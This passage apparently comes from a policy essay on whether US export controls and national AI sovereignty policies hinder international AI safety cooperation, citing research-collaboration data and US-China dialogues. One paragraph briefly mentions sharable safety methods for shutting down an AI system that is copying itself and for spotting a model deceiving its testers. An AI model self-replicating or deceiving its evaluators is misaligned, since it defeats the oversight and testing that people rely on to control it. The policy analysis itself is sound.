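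Even locks later became harder to share. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had considered offering them to Pakistan but decided that American law prevented it. Pakistani officials feared that American equipment might contain a secret switch for disabling their weapons. Some governments have a similar fear about an American kill switch in AI models.

The closest AI equivalent may be a simple method that each country can apply to its own models without outside equipment. Examples include a reliable way to shut down a system that is copying itself, or a way to spot when a model is deceiving its testers. Such methods would be worth giving away if they didn't reveal how to build a stronger model.

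### Have export controls already reduced cooperation?

There is little direct evidence on this question. Bucknall and colleagues state in a footnote that American chip controls have affected cooperation with China on AI, but they don't measure the effect. Their data on research papers show that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and kept that position. The data can't show whether the chip controls affected this cooperation, because they end at about the time any effect would start. The controls began in October 2022, and the
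data for 2023 and 2024 were left out because they were incomplete.

The controls haven't prevented all cooperation. The Geneva dialogue took place 19 months after they began, and the two governments agreed on the incident channel while the United States refused to discuss chips. Nobody can tell whether they would have agreed on more without the controls. The American rule on rented chips followed less than two months later, and it may have made Chinese officials less willing to share information, but there is no public evidence of that yet.

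Evidence on sovereignty policies is mostly expert opinion. According to the Stanford memo, debates about AI sovereignty in many middle powers and emerging economies focus on dependence on foreign companies and access to technology, and rarely on shared catastrophic risks. But these governments might have paid little attention to catastrophic risks even without sovereignty policies, so this doesn't show that the policies pushed safety aside. The memo also predicts that their interest in these risks will grow if powerful models start to cause serious harm across borders.

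Researchers could learn more by comparing the number of joint papers, joint tests and shared incident reports before and after countries imposed controls. Joint papers would be the easiest to count. Governments keep many incident reports secret and shared very few about AI before 2022, so there is almost no baseline for them.

Other disputes have stopped safety talks between China and the United States before. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held the first session of their AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, so this dialogue may be vulnerable in the same way. Their trade truce was due to end on 10 November 2026, and the presidents extended it by only two months.
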